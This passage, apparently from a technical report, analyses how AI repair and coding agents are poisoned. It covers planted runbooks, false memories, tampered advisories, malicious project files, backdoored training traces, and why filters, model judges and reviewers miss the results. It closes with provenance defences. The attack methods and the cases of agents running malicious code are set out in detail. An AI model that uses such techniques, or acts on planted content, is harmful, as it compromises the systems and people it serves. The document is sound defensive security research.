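It selects past incidents by meaning. A language model turns each incident into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about. ARGUS scales every embedding to length 1, so the similarity of two texts is

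cos θ = **a** · **b**

where **a** and **b** are their embeddings and θ is the angle between them. The model receives up to three past incidents that score above 0.55. Senja and colleagues set this threshold cautiously because alerts about unrelated faults share a lot of vocabulary. ARGUS also had only ten past incidents on file, so a single misleading match could have had a disproportionate effect on the diagnosis.

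To exploit a system like this, an attacker has to get a document retrieved and then get the model to act on it. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) builds its planted documents from two parts, one for each task. Repeating the expected question in the first part got the document retrieved over 97% of the time, and never for unrelated questions. For a repair agent, the "question" is the alert. ARGUS can rely on keywords because Kubernetes alerts have standardised names, which an attacker can also predict.

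Suppose a contractor with permission to edit the tea shop's runbooks adds one for failed payments, with a step that installs the database from the contractor's own repository. The runbook can go unread for months. When payments next fail, for whatever reason, the search program retrieves it for the agent.

This is retrieval poisoning. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, defines it as adding an entry *k*\* to a shared knowledge base *K* so that, for a query *q*\* that the attacker has in mind,

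*k*\* ∈ Retrieve(*K* ∪ {*k*\*}, *q*\*)

and the entry corrupts the agent's decision. Ge's *K* corresponds to the stored part of what a repair agent knows about fixes.

*Machine Against the RAG* studies a different aim, called jamming. A jamming document, or blocker, stops the model from usefully answering a question it could otherwise have answered. In a repair loop, jamming would leave the fault unrepaired. That could help an attacker who is already inside or who wants an outage, but it would not create a new weakness. Jamming is also easier to notice than a poisoned runbook, which leads to a finished repair and a closed case. If the agent reports no solution, someone will probably call an engineer.

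Ge points out that an infected agent may also write further poisoned entries as it carries out its tasks. Some systems would make this easier because they learn their procedures from experience. *Incident Memory* (2026), for example, derives playbooks from the records of earlier incidents and links each one to the amount of evidence supporting it. If those records include a false repair that the agent marked as successful, it counts as supporting evidence.

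Most of the evidence that such attacks work comes from agents that do jobs other than repair. The closest match to a poisoned runbook is *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), which tests AI security agents on practice hacking challenges. The researchers wrote plausible security guides that each contained a false claim, and let the agents retrieve them. They chose claims that an agent could not check by reading the code it had, such as how an outside service behaves. Each guide took 30 to 60 minutes to write and could mislead every agent that retrieved it. A false runbook could similarly claim that the tea shop's payment provider rejects database version 8.0, and nothing on the shop's own servers would disprove it.

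*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) studies a system that classifies network traffic by comparing it with stored examples. The attacker plants examples that resemble real attacks but lead the model to label those attacks harmless. The planted examples could enter through outside threat reports or a knowledge base shared by several security teams. The paper tests cases where up to 30% of the stored examples are planted, but describes one or two planted documents as more realistic.

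*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* examines a case involving Quivr, a program that answers questions using a user's own documents. A user added a website that an attacker had compromised, and days later Quivr's answers repeated the attacker's content. The investigator had to connect the operation that stored the page with the separate one that retrieved it.

None of these systems repairs anything. Bilal and colleagues separate evidence from operations agents from evidence carried over from other fields, and the attacks described here belong to the second group. ARGUS shows only how an operations agent picks its documents. Nobody attacked it, and it cannot change the systems it reads. The selection step should carry over well to repair agents because they use the same search methods. It is less clear how often a repair agent would follow a poisoned document, since the agent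 can also read live telemetry that may contradict the document.

Bilal and colleagues nonetheless recommend treating runbooks, tickets and incident reports as untrusted. An agent may use them as leads but should confirm them against independent evidence before proposing a change. This check would expose a false diagnosis more readily than a false remedy, as with a planted log line.

### Documentation inside a project

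Software projects also contain instructions for the people who work on them, and coding agents read these files too. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* described an attack called Friendly Fire that abuses such files. Institute researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf added a few files to a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up addresses and coordinates. In their copy, the main documentation page recommended a script as a routine security check. The script mentioned well-known code-checking tools but also started a malicious program. Another file contained harmless source code that made the program look legitimate.

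The researchers then asked agents to test the library's security. They used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both tools were in modes that let them run a command without the user's approval if an AI classifier considers the command safe. Each agent read the documentation, inspected the script, judged it safe and ran it, which let the attacker run code on the agent's machine.

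The attack led to code execution rather than a misconfigured system. The agent never proposed or applied a fix, so Friendly Fire falls outside the definition of malicious remediation. It is still relevant because a project file changed what the agent treated as the proper procedure. A repair agent that inspects a library before upgrading to it would take the same step.

In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 recognised that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both still ran the program. A cruder attack was less effective. The maintainer of the testing tool jqwik hid an instruction telling AI agents to delete tests and code, and Claude Code detected it, although other agents did not. This fits Pasquini and colleagues' finding that stock injection phrases failed where a plausible answer to the agent's query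 succeeded.

Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. They say they repeated it successfully many times, but they give no success rate and tested only one library. Their results are therefore better evidence that mid-2026 models share the weakness than of how often an attacker could exploit it.

The AI Now Institute concludes that developers cannot fix the problem in the model, and advises against giving untrusted data to any agent that can run arbitrary code. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, that training will not remove the weakness. But he disputes the wider conclusion that AI is unsuited to defence, and blames a design that puts untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment in one process, protected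 only by a classifier. Both positions are arguments against the typical repair agent, which needs to read untrusted data and change a live system.

### What the agent remembers

Many agents keep a memory, a store of notes that carries over between sessions. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) classes false memories as a form of knowledge poisoning, since the attacker plants the content before the agent retrieves it. With memory, though, the attacker may not need edit access, because the agent writes the entry itself.

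*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tracks false memories from when an agent saves them to the harm they cause. In the first session of each test, the agent encounters the attacker's content in a document or message while working on an ordinary task. In a later session, a normal user makes a harmless request, and the test records whether the stored content leads to a specific harmful result.

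The benchmark has 310 cases from office work, daily life, and coding and science. The researchers ran each case once on 24 configurations, which combined three models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5), four memory systems and two harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools and memory). The last column below is calculated from the researchers' averages.

| Stage | Share of all cases | Share of cases that reached the stage before |
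|---|---|---|
| The agent writes to its memory | 91.1% | |
| The false content is in the memory afterwards | 84.2% | 92% |
| The agent recalls it in the later session | 76.1% | 90% |
| The agent adopts it in its decisions | 53.7% | 71% |
| The intended harm occurs | 50.3% | 94% |

Only the adoption stage stopped many attacks, and even there the agent accepted about 70% of the false memories it recalled. The full attack succeeded 34% to 65% of the time, depending on the configuration. No memory system was consistently safer than the others. With MiniMax-M3, for example, replacing the harness's built-in memory with Mem0 lowered the attack's success rate in one harness and raised it in the other.

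One example in the paper shows how a memory can become more dangerous than its source. A document gives a payment procedure that is valid only until 30 June. The agent stores the payment details without the date, and in mid-July it sends money to an obsolete account. The same loss of context could weaken a server. If an engineer told the tea shop's agent to keep the database at 7.4 until Friday and the agent forgot the deadline, it would treat every later upgrade as drift.

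The researchers also tested whether an agent could clean up its own memory. For each poisoned memory, they gave the agent a neutral request that did not identify the false entry. They counted a repair as successful if the false content was gone and every required true memory remained.

The agents removed the false content in 86.3% of cases but kept all the true memories in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. So in about 30% of cases, the agent removed the false memory but also lost something true. The result depended heavily on the surrounding software. With GPT-5.5 and a memory system called A-MEM, selective repair succeeded 93% of the time in the OpenClaw harness and 24% in the Hermes harness.

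Losing a memory can itself be a security problem for a repair agent. If the tea shop's agent deletes the false lesson about version 7.4 along with a true one about the outdated disk image, the next rebuild may bring the old database back. Restoring a copy of the memory saved before the attack would avoid this, but the agent would lose everything it has learned since.

These rates come from general-purpose assistants, and the benchmark starts after the attacker's content has reached the agent. AWS's DevOps Agent learns from operators' corrections, so an attacker would first have to mislead an operator, and far fewer false lessons should be stored. The figures for recall and adoption are more relevant because they measure what an agent does with a stored lesson. A model judged most of the stages, and two human annotators agreed with it on about 91% of a sample of 500 records. The remaining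 disagreement is too small to change the overall results, though it could affect close comparisons between configurations.

### Advisories and updates

A security advisory tells users which versions of a program contain a flaw and which version fixes it. A repair agent can turn the advisory directly into a desired state: if the installed version is lower than *v*\*, install *v*\*. An attacker can corrupt either the version number in the advisory or the software released under that number.

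An attacker can publish or alter an advisory so that it names the wrong "fixed version". A false notice that database version 8.0 introduced a flaw and that 7.4 is safe would lead the tea shop's agent to install 7.4, the vulnerable release, as a security fix. The agent could catch this by checking the database maker's own announcements, unless the attacker controls those too.

An attacker can corrupt the software by breaking into the project that publishes it and adding malicious code to a new release. The advisory can still be accurate. Every honest source recommends installing the newest version, so comparing sources only makes the agent more confident. The final check also passes because the version number is correct.

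The AI Now Institute's brief cites two recent supply-chain attacks of this general type: the April 2026 compromise of Lightning, a library for training AI models, and the Megalodon attack on thousands of GitHub repositories in May. It also mentions automated dependency updates as one way for malicious changes to reach users, but it does not trace either attack through an automated updater. The cases are good evidence that attackers can poison what an updater would install. We have to infer that a repair agent would then install it as a fix, but the inference is a small step, since updaters are built to install new releases.

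An agent that patches within minutes of a release will install a malicious one before anyone has discovered it, when it is most dangerous. Waiting a week gives other people time to find the malicious code, but it also leaves known vulnerabilities open for that week.

A company might try to avoid this choice by having an AI agent inspect each release before installing it. AI Now Institute researchers warn that the inspection could set off their attack. If the release contained the Friendly Fire files, the agent could run the malicious program while checking whether the update was safe, with no developer watching.

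Attackers can also influence which software an agent recommends. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a coding agent chooses software libraries according to how often they have worked. An attacker sends false reports that a secure library has failed and a malicious one has succeeded, and the agent begins to recommend the malicious library to other users.

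A simple version of such an agent would choose the library *i* with the highest

*s*_*i* / *n*_*i*

where *n*_*i* is the number of reports about the library and *s*_*i* the number of successes among them. Suppose the secure library has 950 successes in 1,000 reports. The attacker adds 200 false failures, which lowers its rate from 95% to 79%. For a new library with no history, 100 false reports with 90 successes are enough to produce a rate of 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the attacker can outrank a well-established library with fewer reports than it has, because nothing in the formula rewards a long record.

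These reports, unlike a planted log message, contain no advice or explanation for a filter to detect. Each one looks like an ordinary result, and only the pattern they form is false. The paper suggests watching for a single customer or access key that accounts for most of the bad results for one tool, but an attacker with many accounts could hide that sign. The paper uses this example to illustrate a mechanism and reports no experiment on it.

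### Habits learned in training

All the attacks described so far corrupt what the agent reads. In the notation of the repair loop, they change *D*, *O* or *K* but not π, the procedure that chooses the action. An attacker who can influence the model's training can also change π.

Developers often improve an agent by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on examples of the work it will do. The examples are traces, records of what an agent observed at each step and what it did next. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested whether an attacker could use traces to install a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If *t* is the trigger and *o* is what the agent observes, the backdoored agent follows

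π(*o*) = π†(*o*) if *t* is in *o*, and π\*(*o*) otherwise

where π† is the harmful behaviour and π\* the normal one. An owner who tests the agent without the trigger sees only π\*.

The study examined three routes. In the first, the attacker supplies some of the training traces. In the second, the attacker plants instructions on websites or in tools that a stronger model uses while generating traces, so that the stronger model itself puts the harmful behaviour into them. In the third, the attacker publishes a model that already contains the backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean data.

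The researchers trained small open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on customer-service and web-browsing tasks. Poisoning 2% of the training traces was enough to make the agent leak a user's information over 80% of the time when the trigger appeared. When the poison came from the environment, poisoning 5% of the traces caused a leak in every customer-service test, and poisoning 2.3% caused a leak in 92% of the web tests.

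Further training on thousands of clean examples did not remove the backdoor. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on the customer-service tasks and nearly 100% of the time on the web tasks. This was a hard test for clean training, because half the traces used to create the backdoored model were poisoned. A backdoor created with 2% poisoning might fade sooner.

Performance on ordinary tasks did not reveal the backdoor. On the customer-service tasks, one backdoored model completed 44% of its normal work, up from 23% before fine-tuning. This shows that the fine-tuning as a whole was useful, but not that the poison contributed to the gain. Still, a developer who saw the improvement would have little reason to look further.

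In a repair agent's training data, each trace would pair an incident with a fix. An attacker could pair a certain error code with opening the admin port, and the agent would learn to open the port when it sees that error code while repairing every other fault correctly. To trigger this later, the attacker would only have to get the error code into something the agent reads, such as a field that the website logs. The log would contain no false cause or suggested repair. Cleaning the runbooks and the memory would not remove the habit, because training stores it in the model's weights.

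Repair agents could also acquire such habits from their own history. If a company fine-tunes its agent on repairs that the agent recorded as successful, a malicious remediation that passed its final check becomes a training example. The customer-service experiment used about 4,000 clean traces, so 2% corresponds to roughly 80 poisoned ones. It would be difficult for an outsider to cause that many false repairs, but someone who sells or shares training data could include them directly.

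It may also be harder to teach an agent to make a harmful repair than to leak data. In the experiments, the agent only had to make one extra call to an outside service, whatever else it was doing. A repair that weakens the system has to suit the incident well enough to pass the agent's checks and any reviewer. But such a repair may also be harder to detect. Boisvert and colleagues found that a GPT-5 mini monitor caught every malicious action on the web tasks but none on the customer-service tasks, and they explain that the customer-service calls are harmful only in context. Opening a port also depends on context, because it is sometimes the correct repair.

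## Why filters, tests and reviewers miss a poisoned fix

A poisoned fix may have to pass several checks before it takes effect. A filter can screen the text the agent reads, automated tests can run on the result, scanners and other models can inspect the change, and a person can approve or reject it. The automated checks look for signs such as known styles of attack, wrong outputs or dangerous code. A plausible false fix is false because the owner would not want it, so it may show none of these signs.

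### Filters on incoming text

An input filter is a program, often a small language model, that labels text as safe or suspicious before the agent reads it. Pasquini and colleagues ran their telemetry attack against three of them: PromptShields, a commercial service from Microsoft; Prompt-Guard 2, an open model from Meta; and DataSentinel, a research model trained against simulated attackers who adapt to it. Each filter examined every line the system returned to the agent, one at a time.

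PromptShields and Prompt-Guard 2 missed all the planted messages, and DataSentinel missed 85% of them. None of the three flagged a harmless line.

Pasquini and colleagues suggest two reasons why the filters miss these messages. The filters look for text that tries to replace the agent's task, while the planted messages appear to help with it. Developers also trained PromptShields and Prompt-Guard 2 mainly on ordinary prose, which looks very different from a log. More training on logs might solve the second problem, but the first is harder because a filter that sees a single line can't check whether that line names the real cause.

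DataSentinel's result may be better than it looks, because one attack can plant text in many telemetry entries and the owner could have a single flag stop the agent. In one demonstration, the attack tool's 120 requests left 29 entries containing planted text. If the filter had an independent 15% chance of flagging each entry, it would almost certainly flag at least one. But the entries in one attack carry nearly the same message, so the filter may well miss them all. The published average doesn't show whether its misses were grouped this way.

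Przymus and colleagues tried ready-made filters on their 51 false bug reports. Two versions of Meta's Llama Guard flagged none, two versions of Prompt Guard flagged three between them, and IBM's Granite Guardian flagged five. Asking a general-purpose model whether a report looked suspicious worked better. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, flagged 24 (47%).

It was best at noticing openly suspicious requests. It flagged 8 of the 10 reports asking for test code that leaks secrets or contacts an outside server, but only 6 of the 14 asking the project to remove a security fix. Requests to remove a fix can look legitimate because honest users also complain that security checks are too strict.

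To measure false alarms, the researchers gave the same filter 100 real issues from the requests project, and it wrongly flagged three. GPT-4.1 mini flagged 34, too many to be practical. When o4-mini had to answer in a fixed format, it flagged only one real issue but caught just 18 of the false reports. Przymus and colleagues recommend that projects use the fixed format, but their headline 47% comes from a more sensitive setting.

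### What an accuracy score means

Trad and colleagues had four language models judge the bug reports in SWEADV, their benchmark of 750 false reports. The judges averaged 44.5% accuracy when simply asked to classify each report, and 62.3% when given a list of warning signs, such as invented functions and weakened validation.

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Trad and colleagues also give an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of attacks that raise an alarm):

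F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The judges with the longer instructions averaged 70.9% on this measure.

Accuracy and F1 both depend on what share of the test items are attacks. The paper doesn't state this share, but its figures fit a set of 750 false reports and the 150 genuine ones they came from. On such a set, a program that flagged everything would score 83% on accuracy and 91% on F1, higher than every judge in the test. It would still be useless, because it would also block every genuine report.

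A judge with a modest score can therefore be useful. Under the same assumption, the scores of the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, imply that it caught about 60% of the false reports and flagged very few honest ones. A coin flip would catch half of the false reports but also flag half of the honest ones.

### Tests of function

After the agent writes a patch, the project's automated tests check whether the program still works. Przymus and colleagues ran the full test suites on all 51 patches. Twelve patches failed outright. Four caused extra failures, but no more than the project tolerates to allow for tests that fail unpredictably. The other 35 caused no new failures.

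| What the false report asked for | Patches | Failed | Extra failures tolerated | No new failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated work | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| A pointless repair | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Harmful test code | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Insecure program code | 14 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Removal of a security fix | 14 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Most tests give a program ordinary input and compare the output with the expected result. A protection usually does nothing to ordinary input. Let *M* be the set of inputs on which the protection acts, and *X* the set of inputs in the tests. If someone removes the protection and changes nothing else, the program behaves as before on every input outside *M*. The tests can detect the removal only if

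*X* ∩ *M* ≠ ∅

that is, if at least one test input would have triggered the protection. In the Django example, *M* contains only text with a very long unfinished tag full of opening brackets. A developer testing whether the function removes tags would have no reason to write such text. A developer testing the protection itself would.

Security fixes often come with such a test, which probably explains why tests were best at catching removed fixes. Rejecting every patch with a new test failure might have stopped ten of the 14 removals, but it would also block legitimate patches whenever an unreliable test failed.

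An agent can also remove a protection and the test for it together. If a bug report describes refusing certain input as a defect, a test that checks for the refusal looks out of date, and the agent could reasonably delete it. Przymus and colleagues point out that attackers may also target test files directly.

Tests of a live system have the same gap. A test purchase at the tea shop would succeed on the attacker's build of the database, because the attacker has good reason to supply one that works.

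### Scanners and model judges

Static analysis examines code without running it, usually by matching it against rules for dangerous patterns. GitHub's scanner, CodeQL, flagged none of the 51 patches that Przymus and colleagues tested. This is least surprising for patches that removed a fix, since deleting a check may leave no dangerous line for a rule to match.

Trad and colleagues ran two other scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, on patches that repaired the real bug but also contained the weakness. Semgrep flagged 32% to 40% of them, depending on which model had written the patch, and Bandit flagged 10% to 13%. Semgrep did best when the weakness used a recognisable operation, such as running a command. It did worse on path traversal and denial of service, where the same code can be safe or dangerous depending on what surrounds it.

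The researchers then gave language models the patch along with Semgrep's and Bandit's findings. In a final test, the models also saw the bug report, so they could compare the requested change with what the patch did. The table gives averages over all scanners or judges of each kind.

| Check | What it examines | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | The patch | 39.4% | 37.0% |
| Model judge | The patch and the scanners' findings | 55.4% | 61.8% |
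| Model judge with combined evidence | The bug report, the patch and the scanners' findings | 65.9% | 72.4% |

The best judge with combined evidence was again Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 75.8% accuracy and an F1 of 82.3%. It reached 98.1% accuracy on reports in the style of SWExploit, the earlier attack tool. The SWEADV reports are harder to detect even though Trad and colleagues refined them only against a repair agent. An attacker who also refined them against a judge might get more of them past it.

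To find out why the judges failed, the researchers sampled 600 attacks that the combined check had missed and used another model, GPT-5.4, to sort the judges' explanations. In 359 cases, the judge had accepted the dangerous code as part of an ordinary bug fix or feature. In 161, it had looked for an explicit statement of malicious intent and found none. In others, it had treated the code as a security audit, a debugging aid or simply bad engineering.

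One patch that the judge missed added an option to skip certain checks. It also searched the computer's settings for secrets and wrote fingerprints of them to disk, which the judge accepted as part of the feature. Comparing a patch with its bug report works well for catching changes the report never mentioned. In SWEADV, the false report asks for the dangerous helper, so a close match can make the patch look more legitimate.

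Przymus and colleagues also had GitHub Copilot review their patches. It made at least one security-related comment on 30 of the 51, but only one of those comments was among its high-confidence remarks. Comments on 17 patches were in a low-confidence section that a reviewer has to open. Somebody still has to read the comments and decide whether they matter. The study reports false alarms for the input filters but not for Copilot, so it is unclear how often legitimate patches receive similar warnings.

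### Human approval

A human reviewer can ask whether a repair makes sense for the specific system. But the agent writes the explanation the reviewer reads, and that explanation can make a planted diagnosis more convincing than the attacker's own version.

Pasquini and colleagues found that agents often add true details about the system to the false cause, such as the web server's exact version number. In one example from their extended paper, the planted text blamed an incompatibility between the web server and the database. The agent added in its report that the trouble had followed a recent restart or redeployment of the web server, which was probably true because the researchers redeployed the application before every trial. In another example, the agent recommended the attacker's package source and advised the operator to try the change in a staging environment, a separate copy of the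 system, before applying it to the real one.

A careful reviewer might check the version number or the restart time, find it correct and trust the rest of the report. How much a true detail should count depends on the ratio

P(detail | planted diagnosis) / P(detail | honest diagnosis)

The agent can look up the version number whether or not somebody has misled it, so the detail is almost no evidence either way. Pasquini and colleagues argue that such details will still make people and model judges less suspicious. This is plausible, but they did not test it on reviewers.

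Several of the false diagnoses blamed "page not found" errors on a failure to set up encryption. If encryption fails, the browser normally can't send its request, so the server can't reply "page not found". An engineer who noticed this would reject the diagnosis and probably the fix too. The attack would be more likely to work on someone who knows less about web servers or has approved many sound proposals from the same agent.

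The best evidence on human judgement comes from Przymus and colleagues, who had an experienced developer and a security specialist read the false bug reports. Both found the reports plausible at first glance but thought people could stop most of them by looking more closely. Requests to send secrets to an outside server stood out, while requests to undo a security fix were much harder to spot. These findings are the opinions of two experts rather than a measured detection rate. The paper also doesn't mention a time limit or honest reports mixed in with the false ones, both of which a maintainer would face.

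None of these studies reports an experiment in which people approved or rejected a mix of honest and poisoned fixes, so they don't show how much protection human approval provides or whether the details that agents add weaken that protection.

### How many alarms are real

Even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers with false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one bug report in 1,000 is adversarial, and a filter catches 47% of adversarial reports and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. The one in 1,000 is a guess, the 47% is o4-mini's result, and the 2% is an assumption, slightly below the three false alarms in 100 that Przymus and colleagues measured.

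| | Reports | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 100 | 47 | 53 |
| Honest | 99,900 | 1,998 | 97,902 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,045 | 97,955 |

The share of alarms that are real is

47 / 2,045 ≈ 2.3%

A reviewer would find about one attack in every 44 alarms, and 53 attacks would raise no alarm. After dismissing dozens of alarms set off by honest reports, the reviewer may start to dismiss alarms by habit. Przymus and colleagues warn that this kind of fatigue leads people to switch filters off.

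This result depends heavily on the assumed share of adversarial reports. If one report in 20 were adversarial, perhaps because someone was targeting the project, about 55% of alarms would be real. The filter could therefore be valuable during an attack even if false alarms make it a nuisance the rest of the time.

### Reasons to keep the checks

The filter in this example still makes a reviewer far more effective. A reviewer with time to read 2,045 of the 100,000 reports would find 47 attacks by reading the flagged ones, compared with about two if they chose reports at random.

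Filtering is also cheap. Checking a report with o4-mini cost about $0.003, while the agent's attempt to repair it cost $0.87. If one report in 1,000 were adversarial, filtering would cost more than it saved in wasted repairs, but a few dollars per 1,000 reports is a small price for stopping some of the attacks.

Simple defences are most useful against crude attacks. For example, the best judge scored almost perfectly on the SWExploit-style reports. Standard injection phrases also failed against the telemetry agent, but that was due to GPT-4o itself, since no filter was running.

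Combining checks catches more false reports, but the gain is limited because reports that get past one check are more likely than average to get past the next. The o4-mini filter caught 24 of the 51 false reports, and Copilot commented on 30 of the resulting patches. If their misses were independent, the two together would catch about 40, but they caught 35. Adding the project's tests raised the total to 38. The figure of 35 assumes that a person reads Copilot's comments, including the low-confidence ones, and acts on them.

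Stronger models have generally been better at detecting attacks. The o4-mini filter caught everything GPT-4.1 mini did and more, and GPT-4.1 resisted the telemetry attack somewhat better than GPT-4o. But a model that can recognise an attack may not do so while repairing a bug. Claude Opus 4.5 followed most of the hardest SWEADV reports when its task was to fix the bug, whereas Trad and colleagues explicitly told their judges to look for attacks. They did not test Opus 4.5 as a judge, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the results give an owner some reason to run a separate judge, even one built on the same model as the repair agent.

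## Checking where the desired state came from

Filters, tests and reviewers judge a fix by its content, and a well-made false fix can look ordinary. An owner can also check its provenance, meaning verifiable evidence of who produced an input, how, and whether anyone has altered it since. A planted log entry may describe a sensible repair, but a website visitor wrote it, and the tea shop's owner never gave visitors authority over the shop's software.

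### Four things to verify

A full provenance check covers an input's author, process, integrity and freshness.

| Property | What the check establishes | Problem it could catch at the tea shop |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A trusted person or program produced the input | A stranger adds a runbook that names a new software repository |
| Process | The input went through the required steps, such as review | Someone builds "version 8.0" on a private computer |
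| Integrity | Nobody has changed the input since then | Someone alters the database package on a download server |
| Freshness | The input is the current version | A download server presents last year's list of releases as today's |

Most of these checks rely on digital signatures. An author signs the content with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature fits that exact content. A valid signature is good evidence of who signed the content and that it hasn't changed since, provided nobody has stolen the private key. It doesn't show whether a colleague reviewed the content or whether a newer version exists.

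The documents an agent retrieves are often unsigned, but a system can still record their origin. In their paper on threat monitoring, Zhang and colleagues recommend logging each retrieved document's source, author and freshness, and a hash of the retrieved text. With such a log, the tea shop's owner could discover that a contractor had changed the runbook for failed payments a week before the agent used it.

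### Signed commits

Git lets an author sign a commit, and Argo CD can refuse to sync an application if one of its sources lacks a trusted signature. To set this up, the owner imports the public keys of trusted people and writes a policy for each repository.

According to Argo CD's *Source Verification Policies*, the original version of this check verified only the commit that the application currently pointed to. Suppose an attacker steals an engineer's repository password, but not the signing key, and adds an unsigned commit that opens the tea shop's admin port. Argo CD refuses to apply it. Another engineer then adds a signed commit that changes the number of web servers. A Git commit represents the whole set of files, so this one includes the open port, and Argo CD applies both changes. Red Hat lists this as a limitation of the older check.

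Argo CD's *Git GnuPG signature verification* describes a strict mode for version 3.5 that verifies the signatures on the target commit and all its ancestors. Many repositories have some unsigned history, so a trusted person can add a signed "seal" commit to vouch for everything before it, and the check goes back no further than the latest seal. This avoids rewriting the history, but someone who seals it without reading it could approve an attacker's commit.

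Strict mode covers Git repositories but not Helm charts (packaged templates for Kubernetes) or configuration in container registries. It also skips any repository that matches no policy. A commit signature cannot protect settings outside the repository, such as parameter overrides, which take precedence over the repository's own settings.

How well a signature identifies the author depends on the key. Argo CD's documentation gives GitHub's own key as an example of a key to import. GitHub uses this key to sign edits and merges made through its website, so an owner who trusts the key also trusts every account that can change the repository that way, including any an attacker has taken over.

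Operators can similarly configure Flux to require a trusted signature on a Git commit or tag, or on configuration in a container registry, before it uses the files.

### Build attestations

An attestation is a signed statement about how a piece of software was produced. It can provide evidence of which source code went into a package, which a signature on the package does not show. The in-toto project defines a common format for attestations, in which the statement identifies the software by its hash and includes claims about it, such as which service built it and from which repository.

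SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades this kind of evidence. Its Build Track covers tampering during or after the build, and Level 3 of that track requires a hardened build service. Version 1.2 also has a Source Track for the repository. Level 2 of the Source Track concerns the repository's history and provenance, and Level 3 requires continuous enforcement of technical controls.

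CNCF TAG Security's *Argo CD Provenance Implementation & Consumption* explains how to verify a published list of Argo CD's components. The user gives a program called slsa-verifier the list, its attestation, the expected source repository and the expected version, and the program confirms that Argo CD's own process on GitHub generated the list. The guide also recommends checking container images with an admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects whatever someone tries to run on a Kubernetes cluster. This is useful because the controller also covers changes that an agent makes directly, without going through Argo CD or Flux.

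The user has to supply the expected repository. The tea shop's attacker could exploit this by building a false database on a reputable service and getting a genuine attestation that links it to the attacker's repository. If the agent took the expected repository from the planted log entry, the check would pass. The owner should name the database maker's repository in the reviewed file, as a fourth line of the desired state that the agent cannot edit.

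### Replayed old versions

A release's signature remains valid after a better version appears. The database maker signed version 7.4 when it was new, so an attacker who controls a download server can offer that version years later as the latest release. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure software updates, addresses this by having the maker also sign the list of current releases.

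Each signed list has a version number and an expiry date. A program that last accepted list number *v* will accept a new list *m* at time *t* only if the signature is valid and

version(*m*) ≥ *v* and *t* < expiry(*m*)

The first condition prevents a rollback, in which the attacker presents an older list. The second limits how long a freeze can last, in which the attacker keeps presenting the same list to hide new releases. TUF gives the shortest expiry time to a small file that points to the current lists. If that file expires after a day, the attacker can hide a new release for about a day before the program detects a problem.

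The tea shop's original fault shows why the list needs an expiry date as well as a version number. When the maintenance job rebuilt the server from an old disk image, it would also have restored an old value of *v*. The server might then have accepted an outdated list that had no expiry date.

TUF does not prevent an agent from deliberately choosing an old release. If the maker's current list still includes 7.4 for customers who need it, a request for 7.4 passes every check, even if a planted diagnosis led the agent to make it.

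Git commits don't expire, and Argo CD's signature policies set no age limit, so someone who can move a branch back to last year's commit can restore an old desired state in which every signature is still valid. The owner can forbid moving the branch backwards and still undo mistakes, because the usual way to undo a change is to add a new commit that reverses it.

### The least trusted input

A repair agent usually combines inputs from several sources. A conclusion is no more trustworthy than the least trusted input that shaped it. If *I*(*x*) is the trust level of input *x*, then a conclusion *c* drawn from *n* inputs has

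*I*(*c*) = min(*I*(*x*₁), …, *I*(*x*_*n*))

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) applies this with only two levels, trusted and untrusted, and data derived from both counts as untrusted. Under this rule, 99 accurate log entries cannot make up for one false one, because a single entry is enough to name a malicious repository and the accurate entries may contain nothing that contradicts it.

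The rule goes back to Biba's integrity model of 1977, which *SPA* (2026) applies to language-model agents. Biba described several policies, including the three below. All three forbid a program from modifying anything more trusted than itself, but they differ in what happens when it reads something less trusted.

| Policy | When a program reads less trusted data | Effect on the tea shop's agent |
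|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | The system forbids it | The agent cannot read the web log, so it can neither learn from it nor fall for it |
| Low-water mark | The program's own level falls to that of the data | The agent can read the log, but afterwards it can only write notes |
| Ring | The program keeps its level | The agent can read the log and change the server, and has to judge the log correctly |

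A typical repair agent works like a program under the ring policy. FIDES, a security system for agents, is closer to the low-water mark. According to *SPA*, FIDES labels the planner's context by combining the labels of everything the planner has seen.

Suppose the tea shop gives the owner's signed file level 3, staff records level 2 and visitors' text level 1, and requires inputs of at least level 2 to install software. In the honest repair, the agent compared the installed version with the file, found the cause in the job history and took the steps from the runbook. All these inputs are at level 2 or above, so they justify the upgrade. In the website attack, the only evidence for the "corrected" build is at level 1, so the agent is not allowed to install it.

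The rule separates the two cases well if the agent can keep its inputs separate. But in the honest case the agent also read the web log, which mixes useful error messages with text from visitors. Under the low-water mark, reading that log would have lowered the agent to level 1 and blocked the upgrade.

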